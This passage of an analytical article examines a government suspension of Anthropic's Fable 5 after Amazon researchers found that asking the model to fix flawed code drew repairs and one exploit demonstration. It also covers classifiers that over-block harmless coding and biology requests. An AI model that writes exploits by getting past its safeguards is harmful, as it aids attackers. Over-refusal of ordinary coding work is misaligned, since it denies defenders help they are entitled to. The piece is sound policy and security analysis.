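Moussouris may have understated the finding slightly. She mentions only test scripts, but Anthropic disclosed on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. She may be describing the same thing, since the obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, also left out the exploit and mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

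The available evidence suggests the capability gain was about zero. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

That comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were already public, so other models were always likely to be able to find them. It doesn't show what would happen if someone asked Fable 5 to fix code containing a flaw that no other available model could find. If the request worked equally well there, the technique could help an attacker a great deal. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder code, which would have addressed the officials' main worry much more directly.

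Anthropic called the technique narrow, which is fair for the type of help it elicited. The model found and repaired flaws and wrote one exploit, but nothing suggests that it would also write ransomware or hide an intruder's tracks. However, the technique might work on a very large number of targets, because people can ask a model to fix almost any program. On the draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards, the technique would probably score above zero for breadth, but the finding would still rate CJS-0 because there was no capability gain.

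The exploit was the only further step towards an attack. Someone who wanted to use it would still have to find a computer running the faulty code, reach it over a network and do something harmful after getting in. Mythos had been alarming because it could link several flaws and carry out a whole attack by itself. Kahn reports that Amazon's technique did not unlock this ability.

Still, in its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic classifies fixing simple or already identified flaws as harmless and developing exploits as high-risk. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was therefore routine defensive work, as Anthropic said, but the safeguards should have stopped the exploit. This was a real failure, though it had very little consequence because even Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit.

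### The officials' case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition, and that a company known for its safety warnings should have agreed to the request.

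Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so it isn't a first-hand account of the calls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach. An official said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

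Both sides may have described the same conversation honestly. Anthropic says its staff told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. An official who considered the matter urgent could easily have heard that as a refusal. But Anthropic later had to train a new classifier to block the technique, which it couldn't have done in 90 minutes. If the deadline was as Anthropic described it, the company could have met it only by withdrawing the models.

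Sacks was right that the consequences would be serious if the technique unlocked everything Mythos could do. Fox Business reports that officials believed it did, and that five companies besides Amazon had found the workaround. Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials. None of these companies has published a finding that outsiders could compare with Amazon's. Moussouris's description of the Amazon report contradicts the claim that the technique unlocked all of Mythos's abilities.

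Officials may have had a second reason. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The account doesn't establish who the group was, how it got in or how the White House found out, and it concerns access to Mythos, not use of Amazon's technique on Fable 5. Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak.

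Some evidence suggests a wider worry about foreign access. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

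This would help explain the order's form. Banning foreign users is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. Including Mythos 5 is also odd, because its approved users already had the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked. Both choices make more sense if officials were worried about who had access to Mythos. But this is an inference from the order's wording, and the only public evidence of Chinese access is still one anonymous source.

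### Who had an interest, and who could check

Anthropic had strong reasons to call the finding minor. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it was preparing to go public, and the order had taken away its best product. The administration had been in a bitter dispute with the company over military use of its models and had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on advanced AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

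Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells it computing, so it could lose a lot from a ban. It is therefore unlikely to have invented the finding. But it also competes with Anthropic for business customers, so it could gain from a ban too.

Moussouris had long experience and a settled opinion, having spent years helping to renegotiate international export controls that had accidentally covered defensive security work. She also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to involve her may have made matters worse. Her politics don't affect whether she described the experiment correctly. It matters more that Anthropic chose her and that she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

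About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that security workers were already getting this kind of help from other models, but not evidence of what Amazon found.

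Other outsiders could check very little. They didn't have the report or the code that Amazon had tested, and they had no access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had already blocked the technique by the time Fable 5 came back. The best independent check came from CAISI, whose researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

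### Acting before the severity is clear

On the evening of June 12, officials had Amazon's finding, their knowledge of what Mythos could do, and Anthropic's statement that other models could find the same flaws. Moussouris published her description three days later. On June 30, Anthropic published its results for the other models, disclosed the exploit and gave its account of CAISI's tests. It would be unfair to judge the decision as if officials had known all this when they made it.

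There is a reasonable argument for suspending a model before anyone has measured how serious a jailbreak is. A company can restore a model within a day, but nobody can undo a theft of data or an attack on a hospital. If officials wait for a full assessment, attackers may use the time. Put roughly, a suspension is worthwhile if:

chance that the jailbreak is serious × harm the suspension would prevent > cost of the suspension

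If there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious, the suspension is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than 20 times the harm it causes. That isn't an absurd assumption for a model that can carry out whole attacks. Anthropic accepts part of the argument, since it says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

The formula counts only harm that a suspension would prevent, which is why the case for this suspension weakened quickly. Attackers could still get the results in Amazon's report from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, which all stayed available. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, but that matters only if the jailbreak gave people more than those models did.

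Government testers could have checked this fairly quickly by giving the same code to a few other models. They could also have used Fable 5 privately to try the technique on harder flaws. A pause of a few days for these tests seems defensible, though even that judgment is generous to Anthropic's critics. On the public evidence, 18 days of controls are much harder to justify, unless officials had undisclosed information about Mythos.

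Anthropic objected mainly to the precedent, arguing that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading company could release a model, because testers can find narrow jailbreaks in all of them. This argument is correct for a rule based only on whether a jailbreak exists. A rule based on capability gain would be more workable, if independent testers could measure the gain before or soon after a suspension.

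### What the suspension and the repair cost

Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was suspended from the night of June 12 until July 1. Anthropic's other models remained available. IBTimes UK reports that the British politician Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had already been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software. There seems to be no public estimate of how many repairs the suspension delayed or how many attacks it prevented.

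Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks or other ways of disguising the same request.

When the classifier blocks a request, the product sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker may therefore still get everything that Amazon's researchers got, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. The classifier did little about the flaws described in the report, but it may be a worthwhile precaution because it keeps attackers from using Fable 5's greater ability on harder code, which nobody had publicly shown the technique to unlock.

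Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking when Fable 5 first came out. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but the 99% figure counts against this. She had also predicted that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders, which the extra refusals support.

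Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* calls the result "friendly fire". It argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to repair their software with a weaker model whenever the classifier stops them. Attackers can meanwhile use open or foreign models. The argument is strongest for small organisations with no security staff, but without figures on how often the classifier interrupts them, it's hard to say how much protection they lose.

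### Later reports and later safeguards

0din was also testing Fable 5 when the model was suspended. It found that at least 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue of known ones still worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the test short, so the true number for Fable 5 is probably higher and the improvement smaller than these counts suggest. The counts also don't measure what an attacker could gain from any of the 11. They do support Anthropic's view that requiring models to have no working jailbreaks would have removed the older models too.

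When the suspension ended, Anthropic opened a public channel on the reporting platform HackerOne for jailbreaks that enable hacking. It said it was forming a team to monitor its main reporting channels at all hours. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials should therefore learn of the next serious finding from Anthropic, with some evidence of its severity, rather than from an investor's chief executive during a call about another subject.

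Anthropic has since loosened at least one set of safeguards. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

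The same improvement may be harder to make for code. A question about a blood test looks different from one about engineering a virus, but a program's owner and an attacker can ask a model to fix the same code in the same words.
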